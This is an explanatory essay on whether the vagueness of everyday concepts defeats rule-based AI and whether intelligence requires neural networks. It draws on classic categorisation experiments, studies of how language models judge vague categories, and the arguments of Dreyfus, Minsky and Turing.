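# Do vague concepts defeat rule-based AI, and does intelligence require neural networks?

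## Rules, neural networks and vague concepts

Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit, readable symbols and works on them using stated rules, logic and search. Its main forms are also called rule-based and logic-based AI. Connectionism is the view that neural networks that learn from examples are the best way to explain or build intelligence. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training, rather than a programmer, sets the numerical strengths of the connections.

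Rule-based, or symbolic, AI and neural networks have competed since the 1950s. One recurring argument against symbolic AI is based on vague concepts, which have borderline cases that no further fact would settle. For example, counting the grains in a medium-sized pile does not settle whether it is a heap. Critics argue that most everyday concepts are vague, while explicit rules need exact conditions. They conclude that no rule-based program can master everyday concepts, so machine intelligence must come from neural networks.

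### One judgement made two ways

Suppose a program has to decide whether an object is a chair. A programmer in the symbolic tradition might begin with three rules:

1. If an object has a seat, a back and legs, and holds one person, it is a chair.
2. If it has a seat and legs but no back, it is a stool.
3. If it seats two or more people, it is a sofa or a bench.

A kitchen chair satisfies rule 1, and anyone can see why the program accepted it. A beanbag chair has no legs and satisfies none of the rules, so the programmer adds a fourth. But the programmer can carefully measure a tree stump with a low backrest carved into the top and still not know which rule to write.

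The smallest possible network for the same job has one output unit and three inputs. Each input is a number from 0 to 1: how much of a back the object has, how far it stands on legs, and how clearly its size suits one person. The unit multiplies each input by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results with a constant, and squeezes the sum *s* into the range from 0 to 1. With weights picked for illustration:

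*s* = 6 × back + 2 × legs + 6 × one-person − 9

output = 1 / (1 + e^−*s*)

| Object | Back | Legs | One-person | *s* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen chair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Beanbag with a moulded back | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Carved stump | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Stool | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Sofa | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |

In practice the weights start at random and training improves them. Suppose the stump is labelled "chair". The target is then 1, and since the output is 0.50, the error is 0.50. A common training rule changes each weight by a small fraction of the error times that weight's input. If the fraction is 0.1, the weight on "back" rises by 0.025, while the weight on "one-person" and the constant each rise by 0.05. The weight on "legs" does not change, because the stump has none. The output for the stump rises to 0.53. Training repeats this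 step over many labelled examples.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a network that does the same thing on a larger scale, sorting photographs of faces. It has one input unit for the brightness of each pixel, output units for the categories, and "hidden" units in between. Training can take hundreds of thousands of rounds of adjustment. If it goes well, the network also sorts pictures outside the training set.

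The network appeals to connectionists because it gives graded answers without anyone having to write a definition. But an output of 0.50 doesn't settle how to classify the stump. If a warehouse must put the stump on one shelf or another, somebody has to choose a cut-off, because training did not discover a hidden boundary. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this choice depends partly on what is useful for trained classifiers. A programmer could also have written the formula above by hand. A trained network differs from a hand-written formula mainly in where its numbers come from and, once there are billions of them, in whether anyone can interpret them.

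### The symbol system hypothesis and its rival

Newell and Simon, two founders of AI research, stated a strong version of the symbolic position in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They defined a physical symbol system as a machine containing symbols, which are physical patterns that combine into larger structures called expressions. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, and the system interprets such an expression by carrying out the process.

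Their hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. They judged intelligence by the human standard of behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

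Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical claim that could be false. Researchers can test the sufficiency half by building programs that do intelligent things, and psychologists can test the necessity half by finding out whether symbol processing explains human thought. Newell and Simon also counted the lack of rival theories in their favour, since neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had produced one that was specific enough.

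The hypothesis does not require concepts to have exact boundaries. A symbol can designate a number between 0 and 1 as easily as a yes or a no, so an argument from vagueness applies to only one way of using symbols. (A separate objection, which *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) traces to Stevan Harnad, is that it is unclear how symbols could mean anything without an outside interpreter.) The hypothesis is a claim about how an intelligent system is organised, so the fact that neural networks run on digital computers is not enough to make it true. Newell and Simon distinguished symbols that designate things from mere strings of zeros and ones.

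Ten years later, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton proposed a specific rival in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). They argued that people outdo computers at seeing, understanding language and planning because these tasks require weighing many constraints at once, each of them possibly imprecise, and the brain's architecture is suited to this. In one of their examples, a 1980 experiment, Isenberg and colleagues played listeners a sound halfway between "to" and "the", followed by another word. Listeners heard "the" when the next word was "joke", usually a noun, and "to" when it was "drive", so the later word helped determine how they heard the earlier one. Having more constraints to use makes people faster, but it slows down a machine that takes one step at a time, because the machine has to check each constraint.

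McClelland and colleagues proposed networks of simple units that excite and inhibit one another until the network settles into a stable state. They did not deny that thought proceeds step by step over seconds and minutes, and they regarded rule-like descriptions as approximations of what the units do. Connectionists have since divided over the role of symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "implementational" connectionists hold that the brain's network implements a symbol processor at a more abstract level of description, while "radical" connectionists would remove symbolic processing from the science of the mind. Only the radical position contradicts the hypothesis that symbols are necessary for intelligence.

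### From the Logic Theorist to language models

Symbolic AI was the leading approach for most of the field's history. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (Avigad, 2025) recounts that history from the perspective of a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, where Simon had worked. At the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, Simon presented the Logic Theorist, a program he had written with Newell and Cliff Shaw to solve problems in formal logic. Neural networks were also on the agenda at Dartmouth, but they fared poorly for the next few decades. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which showed that the simple networks of the day could not compute even "one or the other but not both". Interest in such models then almost disappeared, according to Bowdoin College's course page *Parallel Distributed Processing*. Symbolic AI also had setbacks. Optimism in the 1960s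 gave way to disappointment in the 1970s. Expert systems, which encode specialists' knowledge as rules, revived hopes in the early 1980s, but doubts returned. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

The 1986 work renewed interest in networks, but the practical breakthrough came only with fast graphics processors and large datasets. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) dates the breakthrough in vision to the 2012 ImageNet competition. A network trained on more than a million labelled images almost halved the error rate for recognising a thousand kinds of object, and vision researchers quickly abandoned their hand-engineered methods. AlphaGo, a hybrid that combined networks with explicit search, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion connection strengths, followed in 2020.

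A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it, usually over trillions of tokens. Most use a design called the transformer, in which information at one position in a text can direct attention to another. In 2021 Bengio and colleagues described the use of networks for deliberate, step-by-step reasoning as still in its infancy, but that description is now out of date. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) classes these models as purely connectionist, since they represent information as lists of numbers, and points out that even GPT-3 could solve school mathematics problems by writing out steps that resemble human symbolic reasoning. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that networks now combine familiar parts in new ways, produce novelty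 and learn quickly, all of which had counted as strong evidence that human minds use symbols. But they add that the networks acquired these abilities from data generated by symbolic systems, such as grammars and programming languages.

### Four things that are not vagueness

Arguments about rules and everyday words often use examples of problems other than vagueness. A word is vague if borderline cases remain after everything else is clear.

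A word is *ambiguous* if it has more than one meaning. "Child" can mean someone's offspring of any age or a person who is not yet grown up. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains, a speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended. But "not yet grown up" still has borderline cases. Declaring that "child" means "under eighteen" would not remove them, because that would be a new use of the word for a special purpose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead treats vagueness as a kind of ambiguity among many very similar meanings, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" for "tall". Both accounts distinguish vagueness from ordinary ambiguity, such as that of "bat".

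A word is *context dependent* when its correct application changes with the situation or purpose. Someone who is tall for a jockey is short for a basketball player. A program can handle this by taking the comparison group as an extra input, but "tall for a basketball player" still has borderline cases.

*Ignorance of the facts* is the easiest to mistake for vagueness, because it also leaves people unsure what to say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a boy whose mother cannot tell by looking whether he is obese. Calculating his body mass index may settle the question, and if it doesn't, a chart that compares weight with height may. A case is borderline in the full sense only if no possible inquiry could settle it. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, think that "tall" has an exact boundary and that vagueness is our ignorance of where it lies. If they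 are right, exact rules for everyday concepts exist, but programmers can't use them because nobody can write them down.

*Rules with endless exceptions* cause a different problem from vagueness. An albino tiger refutes the definition of a tiger as a large black and orange feline, but it is clearly a tiger, so the fault is in the rule. "People have ten toes" remains true even if someone has eleven, because speakers do not use it to mean "all people". Such cases require a way to state rules that hold unless an exception is known, and degrees of tigerhood would not help. The beanbag chair is an exception of this kind, whereas the carved stump is a vague case.

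### Three claims in one argument

The case against symbolic AI consists of three claims:

1. Everyday concepts have no exact rules.
2. Rule-based programs therefore cannot handle them.
3. Neural networks are therefore required.

Each "therefore" needs its own defence. Even if no exact rule separates chairs from everything else, a rule-based program could still assign degrees of membership, state defaults with exceptions, or adopt a cut-off that serves some purpose, as doctors do when they define obesity as a body mass index of 30 or more. What the program must do depends on what "handle" means. People disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and sometimes change their own answers, so requiring a program to agree with everyone on every borderline case would set a standard that no person meets. A fairer standard is that the program get the clear cases right and treat the unclear ones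 as unclear.

A simple formula can make graded judgements about a vague word without a neural network. In 1907, long before AI, the mathematician Émile Borel proposed modelling vague words with probabilities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the idea with "tall". The threshold for being tall is treated as uncertain, with a bell-shaped distribution centred on 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. The probability that a man's height exceeds the threshold is then about 16% at 175 cm, 50% at 180 cm, 84% at 185 cm and 98% at 190 cm. The rule that produces these probabilities is explicit, and its two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation, are easy to read.

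"Tall" is an easy case because it depends mainly on one measurement. "Chair" depends on many features, and "fair" on features that people would struggle to list. Rule-based programs may well fail on such concepts. The cause could be the number of exceptions, the work of writing the rules or the difficulty of telling from pixels that an object has a back, but it would not be blurred boundaries. So even if rules do fail, the argument from vagueness does not establish it.

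Even if hand-written rules cannot handle vague concepts, it does not follow that intelligence requires neural networks. Other statistical methods might handle them, and so might a hybrid that uses a network for recognition and rules for reasoning. The success of neural networks shows only that they are one way to do the job.

Each claim needs different evidence. Experiments on how people sort objects and use words, together with philosophical arguments about definitions, can help settle whether everyday concepts have exact rules. Formal logic can establish what rules are able to express, which partly answers whether rule-based programs can handle concepts that lack exact rules. The record of systems in use also matters, because a logic that can represent "chair" in principle may still be impossible in practice to fill in by hand. Testing the claim that networks are required means comparing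 rules, networks and hybrids on the same tasks, and also examining what happens inside trained networks. Griffiths and colleagues describe a range of possible findings, from networks that simply implement a traditional symbol system to networks so unlike one that theories of the mind should drop symbols, and they expect the truth to fall somewhere between. If a network succeeds because training has built something like symbols inside it, networks may be the practical way to get intelligence, and Newell and Simon may still have been right that symbols are necessary.

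## Experiments on how people and language models apply vague categories

The modern form of the claim that everyday concepts have no exact rules comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) what all games have in common. Monopoly has a board, football has two teams, and patience has neither. Wittgenstein suggested that games are like members of a family, who have overlapping similarities but no single feature that they all share. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, illustrated this with four items that have the features AB, BC, CD and DE. Every item shares a feature with another, but no feature belongs to all four.

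Wittgenstein argued from examples. Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis, psychologists at Berkeley, treated the pattern as a hypothesis and tested it.

### What pieces of furniture have in common

They took six broad categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and picked 20 members of each, from the obvious to the marginal. Furniture ranged from chair to telephone, and vehicles from car to elevator. Four hundred students each saw one item from each category and had 90 seconds per item to list its attributes. Two judges then removed plainly false attributes and credited items with obvious ones that the students had left out.

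In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two, none did. Most of these shared attributes also applied to things outside the category. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit, but also of bread.

Rosch and Mervis then gave every attribute a score, equal to the number of items in the category that had it, and added up the scores for each item. In Wittgenstein's pattern, A and E would score 1 each and B, C and D would score 2, so the middle items BC and CD would total 4 and the outer ones 3. They compared these totals with typicality ratings from other students, who had judged on a seven-point scale how well each item fitted their idea of the category. The two rankings matched closely, with correlations ranging from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean an identical order.

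The study also suggests why people feel so sure that a definition exists. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. For clothing, the figures were 21 and none. Someone who thinks of cars, trucks and buses when they hear "vehicle" will find many common features, but few of those features also apply to less typical vehicles such as elevators.

The result is weaker for narrower categories, such as cars, chairs and lamps. When Rosch and Mervis repeated the exercise with pictures of these, many more attributes were common to all the members, so "chair" comes closer to having a definition than "furniture" does. Listing what comes to mind in 90 seconds is also a poor way to find definitions, and Rosch and Mervis conceded that an ingenious philosopher or psychologist can always invent one. They established only that the knowledge people readily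 report does not take the form of a definition.

### Cups, bookends and changed minds

Typicality differs from membership. A penguin is an atypical bird, but it is clearly a bird. Vagueness concerns borderline cases, which two other experiments studied directly.

The linguist William Labov showed people drawings of vessels and asked them to name each one. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (Misra and Rayz, 2021) reports that people named typical shapes consistently but disagreed about intermediate ones, such as a vessel too tall for a bowl but too wide for a cup. When Labov asked people to imagine food in the vessels, they used "bowl" for narrower vessels than before. The boundary therefore depended on context, but there were still borderline cases in each context.

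Labov's experiment, one of the classic demonstrations of a blurred boundary, also produced an explicit rule for that boundary. According to Improbable Research's *Is it a Mug or Cup?* (2017), Labov derived a mathematical definition of "cup" from the answers. It gives a range of width-to-depth ratios within which people regularly say "cup", and a band beyond that range in which the probability of "cup" falls linearly to zero.

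McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 Princeton students for yes-or-no decisions about whether an item belonged to a category. The students judged 540 pairs, such as "apple" with "fruit", and judged them all again in a second session. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was. The first group agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and gave the same answers in both sessions. They disagreed with one another about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their answers between sessions.

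According to a summary quoted in the essay *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, students changed their minds on 22% of intermediate items, but on under 3% of the best examples and clear non-members. Carelessness cannot explain the difference, because the same students were consistent on the clear cases. Still, 22% is well below the 50% expected from someone who tossed a coin each time. It is the rate expected from a person who has a seven-in-eight chance of giving their usual answer on each occasion.

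James Hampton, another psychologist, asked people to judge category membership and found no break between members and non-members. According to the textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories*, they just barely counted sinks as kitchen utensils and just barely excluded sponges, and they just barely counted seaweed as a vegetable but not tomatoes. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) later reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and found that the chance of a "yes" rose with typicality along a threshold curve, much like the curve for "tall" in Borel's model. Some items departed from the curve, partly because unfamiliarity had distorted their typicality ratings. Those distortions reflect ignorance rather than vagueness, so not every irregularity in such data shows that a concept is vague.

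One explanation of the curve, described in the chapter *Theories* (Murphy 2002), is that people compare an item with a weighted list of features. For weapons, "can do harm" has a high weight and "made of metal" a low one. An item gains the weights of the features it has and loses the weights of those it lacks, and it counts as a member if the total passes some cut-off. When the total is near the cut-off, a person who thinks of one more feature on a different day can reverse their answer. No single feature is required, so the theory is consistent with the failure to find defining features. But the calculation is the same kind of sum as the chair formula in the previous section, and a programmer can write it down.

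Another of Hampton's results, which Murphy also discusses, poses a bigger problem for rules. People agree that Big Ben is a clock and that clocks are furniture, but they deny that Big Ben is furniture. A program that stored the first two statements as strict rules would infer that Big Ben is furniture. Murphy attributes this to a change in the basis of comparison. Big Ben is a clock because it tells the time, while clocks are furniture because people put them in their homes. The program's error comes from treating "clocks are furniture" as a rule without exceptions, not from a borderline case.

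### Some odd numbers are odder than others

The typicality research lacked a control to test whether people also give graded ratings to examples of a concept that certainly has a definition. If they do, graded ratings don't show that a concept has no definition.

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman ran that test in *What some concepts might not be* (1983). Alongside fruit, vegetables, sports and vehicles, they used four concepts with apparently exact definitions: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure. In the first experiment, people rated some members of the exact concepts as better examples than others, as they did with fruit. In the second, people had to confirm statements of membership as quickly as they could, and were faster for the better examples in both kinds of category. In research of this sort, educated adults have called 400 a better even number than 798.

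The third experiment ruled out the explanation that people grade odd numbers because they think oddness comes in degrees. Armstrong and colleagues asked a new group whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. These people judged "odd number" to be well defined, but still graded odd numbers when they were then given the rating task.

"Odd number" has an exact definition and still yields graded ratings, so graded ratings for "fruit" cannot show whether "fruit" has an exact definition. The ratings measure something else, perhaps how easily an example comes to mind or how much it looks like the usual cases. Rosch and Mervis's instructions also combined poor fit with non-membership, because a 7 on their scale meant that an item fitted the category very poorly "or is not a member at all".

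Armstrong and colleagues proposed a dual theory, in which a concept has both a core and a procedure for spotting its instances. The core of "odd number" is that division by two leaves a remainder. The spotting procedure is quick and rough, and it produces the graded judgments. The theory did not establish that everyday words have definitions. Armstrong and colleagues also argued that lists of features, weighted or not, are too limited to describe mental categories in general.

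The earlier typicality ratings lose most of their force as evidence. The yes-or-no answers hold up better, but educated adults are also more likely to accept an equilateral triangle as a triangle than a scalene one, so people can waver over a category even when its boundary is exact. Anyone unsure whether 798 is even can check by dividing it by two, but nobody has found a comparable test for whether bookends are furniture. The lack of such a test, together with the lack of shared attributes, supports the first claim, more so for broad categories like furniture than for narrow ones like chair. It does not refute Williamson's view that the boundary is exact but unknown.

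### Why a machine would need vague words

Kees van Deemter, a computational linguist, argues against designing machines to avoid vague words and speak only in measurements. In a passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *The Precise Importance Of Vagueness*, he gives the example of birds that are neither clearly grey nor clearly not grey, and calls this kind of vagueness crucial for computers and robots that communicate with people. Misra and Rayz describe a system that has exact readings for a road on a winter night and has to tell a driver how icy it is. The driver wants a word and would have no use for most of the digits.

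According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a word without a boundary can still carry information by changing probabilities. Hearing "tall" rules out no height, but makes greater heights more likely than before. The previous section's model of "tall", with its uncertain threshold around 180 cm, shows this effect in numbers. Suppose a listener thinks a man is equally likely to be any of five heights, then learns that he is tall. The listener multiplies each starting probability by the chance that "tall" applies at that height, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

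| Height | Chance that "tall" applies | Before hearing "tall" | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 cm | 2% | 20% | 1% |
| 175 cm | 16% | 20% | 6% |
| 180 cm | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 185 cm | 84% | 20% | 34% |
| 190 cm | 98% | 20% | 39% |

The listener's average estimate rises from 180 to about 185 cm, though the speaker never had to measure anyone. The encyclopedia describes this as a main function of vague words, which let people who are unsure of the exact figure say something true and useful. "Around 70" works the same way, since it conveys that 70 is more likely than 60 without listing probabilities.

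Van Deemter argues that any machine that talks with people needs vague language. His argument does not settle how to build such a machine, and the calculation above needs only a formula with two numbers.

### Language models before and after 2025

Language models learn from text in which people constantly use vague words, so they might learn how people handle borderline cases without anyone writing a formula. Misra and Rayz ran an early test of this in 2021. They used a version of RoBERTa, a network trained to fill in missing words, that had been further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave it 13,410 pairs of statements and conclusions, such as "It is 70 degrees in the living room" and "It is warm in the living room", and recorded the probability it assigned to the label "entailment".

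At 70 degrees, with no unit given, "cool" scored 0.93, "warm" 0.90, "hot" 0.71 and "cold" 0.002. Across the whole range, the scores for "hot" were close to the square of the scores for "warm". Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, had proposed squaring a word's score to represent "very", so "hot" behaved roughly like "very warm". Some scores were plainly wrong. At 50 °C, hotter than almost any weather on Earth, they leaned towards cold rather than hot. Misra and Rayz collected no human answers, so the study showed that the scores varied by degree in a plausible way, but not that they matched people's judgements.

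### A probability is not a degree of membership

Misra and Rayz warned against reading their scores as degrees of membership. A score of 0.71 estimates how likely "entailment" is to be the right label for that pair of sentences. It does not mean that the room is 71% hot, because several things can change the estimate without changing how hot the room is.

A classifier can give a label an intermediate probability even when the object is not a borderline case. One reason is doubt about the facts. A blurred photograph of a perfect cup may get 0.6 for "cup", although the object is fully a cup. Another reason is competition between labels. Many classifiers compute a raw score for each label, raise *e* (about 2.718) to each score, and divide each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a classifier has only the labels "cup" and "mug". A vessel that fits both labels perfectly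 might score 5 for each, which gives each label a probability of 0.5. A garden hose that scores 0 for each gets the same probabilities, although it belongs to neither category.

Habits of phrasing also affect a language model's next-word predictions. After "A tomato is a", the model assigns some probability to "fruit" and "vegetable", but also some to "good", because people write "a good source of vitamin C". The probability of "fruit" therefore depends on how writers finish such sentences as well as on what tomatoes are.

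Even a probability that matched human labels perfectly would not show whether people disagree with each other or are each unsure. If half of all people say that an olive is a fruit, they may be split into two groups with firm views, or everyone may be unsure. McCloskey and Glucksberg could tell these cases apart because they questioned the same people twice.

The problem matters in law because some lawyers have proposed asking language models for the ordinary meaning of words. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested this proposal on a large scale. The models' judgements varied with the phrasing of the question and with the model's family and size, and some models matched people only under certain phrasings. Neither the models' answers nor the underlying probabilities reliably showed what ordinary speakers think.

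### How closely current models match people

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison, using data from the old experiments. It digitised the ratings of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, and tested more than 40 language models on them. It took each model's embedding of a word, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, and grouped words by how close their embeddings were, rather than asking the models questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories, the groups averaged about 0.55 at best. To measure typicality, it checked whether "robin" lay closer to "bird" than less typical birds did. The correlation with the human ratings was below 0.2 for most models, but 0.38 for BERT, a small and much older network.

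Shani and colleagues conclude that the models capture the broad categories but miss their internal structure. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because the distance between two embeddings reflects only part of what a network has learned. A model may answer questions about robins and penguins well even if the distances between its embeddings for single words do not match human judgments. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so the study excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

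Other ways of measuring give better results. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations of concepts from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to predict which of three things people would pick as the odd one out. Disagreement between people limits the accuracy of such predictions to about 68%. The model's predictions fell below that limit and were weaker on features that people judge by sight. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) studied 187 everyday categories in Italian and had models pick the more typical of two examples. The models did better when the examples differed widely in how typical they were.

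Asking the models directly works better still. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) used statements like "lions have manes", which people accept although lionesses have none. Models estimated how common each feature is in its category and how strongly it indicates that category rather than another, a measure Rosch and Mervis also used. Averaged over groups of models, the answers correlated with human averages at 0.79 to 0.87 for how common a feature is, and at 0.73 to 0.75 for how strongly it indicates the category. Individual models ranged from 0.34 to 0.85. These judgements differ from Shani and colleagues' typicality scores, so neither set of figures refutes the other, but the newer results make it likely that part of the earlier gap came from the method. The human standard also varies from person to person. Lawrence Barsalou reported in 1987 that two people's typicality ratings correlate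 at only 0.3 to 0.6, although group averages are very stable.

Results on borderline cases are mixed. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models that take both images and text name typical colours as people do but diverge significantly on less typical shades. *VAQUUM* (2025) compared such models with people on words like "few" and "many" for the number of objects in a picture. The models followed the human pattern to some extent, but how well they did depended on the method of testing. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models put "likely" and "unlikely" in the same order as people do but attach higher probabilities to them. A user told by a model that a risk is "unlikely" may therefore assume a lower probability than the model attaches to the word.

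The closest modern counterpart to the bookends experiment is *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers 14 studies in which people had sorted texts into categories. It compared each model with one human coder at a time, after using the other coders to identify the texts people disagree about. Models and people disagreed mostly over those texts, and different models also disagreed with one another far more on them than on other texts. This is what one would expect if the difficulty lies in the categories or the texts rather than in the models.

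Agreement about where a category's border lies does not ensure that any single answer conveys doubt about a borderline case. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) treats this as a risk in its own right. People on a panel may disagree about whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under some rule, and their disagreement is a sign that the case is borderline. Someone who asks one model gets one answer and may never learn this.

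## The argument that everyday concepts cannot be put into rules

The experiments give fair grounds for thinking that people use words like "furniture" without knowing a definition of them. Critics of symbolic AI go further and conclude that no program of explicit rules could master such words. Set out in full, their argument has five steps:

1. Intelligent action requires a command of everyday concepts, such as "bowl", "game" and "fair".
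2. No finite list of exact conditions settles what is a bowl, a game or a fair decision.
3. A rule-based program can apply a concept only by checking a finite list of exact conditions.
4. So no rule-based program can have a command of everyday concepts.
5. So no rule-based program can act intelligently.

The last two steps follow from the first three. Few people dispute premise 1 for a machine that has to cope with the ordinary world, though a chess program can do without the concept of a bowl. The dispute is about premises 2 and 3, and much of it comes from the phrase "exact conditions", which can mean either a definition in ordinary words or any precise instruction that a computer carries out.

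### Dreyfus's version

The best-known version comes from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had taught at MIT alongside some of the leading AI researchers. His book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) criticised the programs of the 1950s and 1960s, including Newell and Simon's, which used rules of thumb to search through explicit alternatives. He argued that people recognise most things without consulting a list of features, and that no such list would be good enough.

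One of his reasons is that people's purposes decide which features matter. Pens used to have sharp points. When a writing instrument appeared with a ball at the end, people called the ball a point and the instrument a pen, presumably because they cared most that the mark would not rub out. A program with "has a sharp point" among its fixed conditions would not have classified the new instrument as a pen. This problem comes from context and changing use and has little to do with vagueness, since nobody thinks of a ball-point as a borderline pen.

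Dreyfus also took Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance further than Rosch and Mervis later did. In their illustration, the items AB and BC share exactly the same feature, B. Dreyfus thought that relatives need not share any feature exactly, because a "shared" build or eye colour is itself only a resemblance. However long the list of features, someone could invent a new relative whose features resemble those on the list but exactly match none of them, and people would still see the likeness.

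Dreyfus's most general argument, which he took from Wittgenstein, is that a complete theory of how people use words would need endless rules. A rule for using a word fits only some situations, so the theory also needs rules for recognising those situations, then rules for applying those rules, and so on. People escape this regress because the right interpretation is usually obvious in the middle of an activity. A computer has no activity of its own to rely on, so it has to start from data that need no interpretation, such as the holes in a punched card or the grid of light values from a television camera. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could build everyday situations out of such data.

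He accused AI researchers of taking four things for granted:

- The biological assumption: at some level, the brain works with something like on/off switches.
- The psychological assumption: the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules.
- The epistemological assumption: rules can describe everything people do that is not arbitrary, and a computer can use those rules to do the same things.
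- The ontological assumption: the world consists of facts that are independent of one another and of any situation.

The biological and psychological assumptions are about people, and, as Dreyfus acknowledged, a machine could be intelligent without working as people do. Planets do not solve equations as they orbit the sun, and cyclists do not calculate that the curve of their path should be inversely proportional to the square of their speed, but equations describe both motions. An AI researcher therefore needs only the epistemological assumption and the ontological one that supports it. Dreyfus objected that a formula for what people can do is not yet a program that does it in a real situation. For example, linguists had written rules for which sentences are grammatical, but not for what a speaker means by a sentence on a particular occasion.

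Dreyfus illustrated the gap with the sentence "The idea is in the pen". Someone discussing promising authors understands it at once, and also notices that it is odd. A program with rules about the sizes of objects that fit into pigpens, playpens and fountain pens can only reject the sentence or guess. The programmer could add a rule for such cases, but speakers could break that one too and still be understood. Dreyfus admitted that people only feel they could go on breaking rules for ever, and that the feeling might be wrong.

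Later systems count against part of this argument. Vision networks start from the kind of grid Dreyfus had in mind, and language models start from numbered fragments of words. Neither needs further rules for interpreting its input, and current language models can explain sentences as odd as the one about the pen. Context-free data turned out to be a good enough starting point for much intelligent behaviour. His criticism of hand-written lists of features has held up better. Dreyfus himself briefly distinguished the two issues, writing that a program can simulate a network of neurons but that such a program is "in no sense a heuristic program". He saw no promise in networks either, and dismissed the people still working on them as having "produced no interesting results".

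### Minsky on specialities and common sense

Marvin Minsky was one of Dreyfus's main targets, but he came to agree with part of the complaint. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (reprinted in *AI Magazine* in 1991), Minsky (1990) asked why machines could compete with human specialists but fail at things that children find easy. He answered that a speciality exists because somebody has found a model that works in isolation from most other knowledge. Its rules are reliable inside the speciality, but in the commonsense world "we rarely find rules that precisely apply". Engineers could build robots to assemble intricate machinery in a factory, where conditions hardly vary, but not robots to help with ordinary housework.

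Minsky thought that logic makes the problem worse because it allows no near misses. A rule that begins "for all X" applies only to things that fit its conditions exactly. Outside mathematics, he argued, people should read such a rule as claiming only that it is likely to be useful for certain goals when applied to the things under consideration at the moment. Similarity also depends on goals. Two armchairs of the same shape are equally good to sit in, but if one is much heavier, they are very different to someone who has to carry them upstairs.

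Minsky still saw a role for symbols. He judged purely numerical networks to be bad at reasoning and wanted systems that combined them with symbolic methods. So he accepted that rules without exceptions fail in everyday life, but not that neural networks were the only alternative.

### Turing's reply, and a sealed machine

Alan Turing had already answered an argument of this kind, which he called the argument from "informality of behaviour", in the paper that proposed judging machines by their conversation (Turing, 1950). A driver might have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault may make both lights appear together. The driver may decide that stopping is safest, but that may cause another problem. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules to cover every eventuality, even for traffic lights.

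He did not agree that people therefore cannot be machines. As he reconstructed it, the argument is that a person who lived by a definite set of rules would be no better than a machine, that people have no such rules, and that people are therefore not machines. The conclusion does not follow, because there may be machines that do not live by such rules either. The same reasoning would show that cats are not animals, because all dogs are animals and cats are not dogs.

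Turing thought the argument was appealing because people confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. *Rules of conduct* are instructions that a person can be aware of and act on, such as "stop at red lights". *Laws of behaviour* are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A person or a machine may have complete laws of behaviour without having complete rules of conduct. Failing to find such laws also does not show that they do not exist. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. It used only 1,000 units of storage, yet he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

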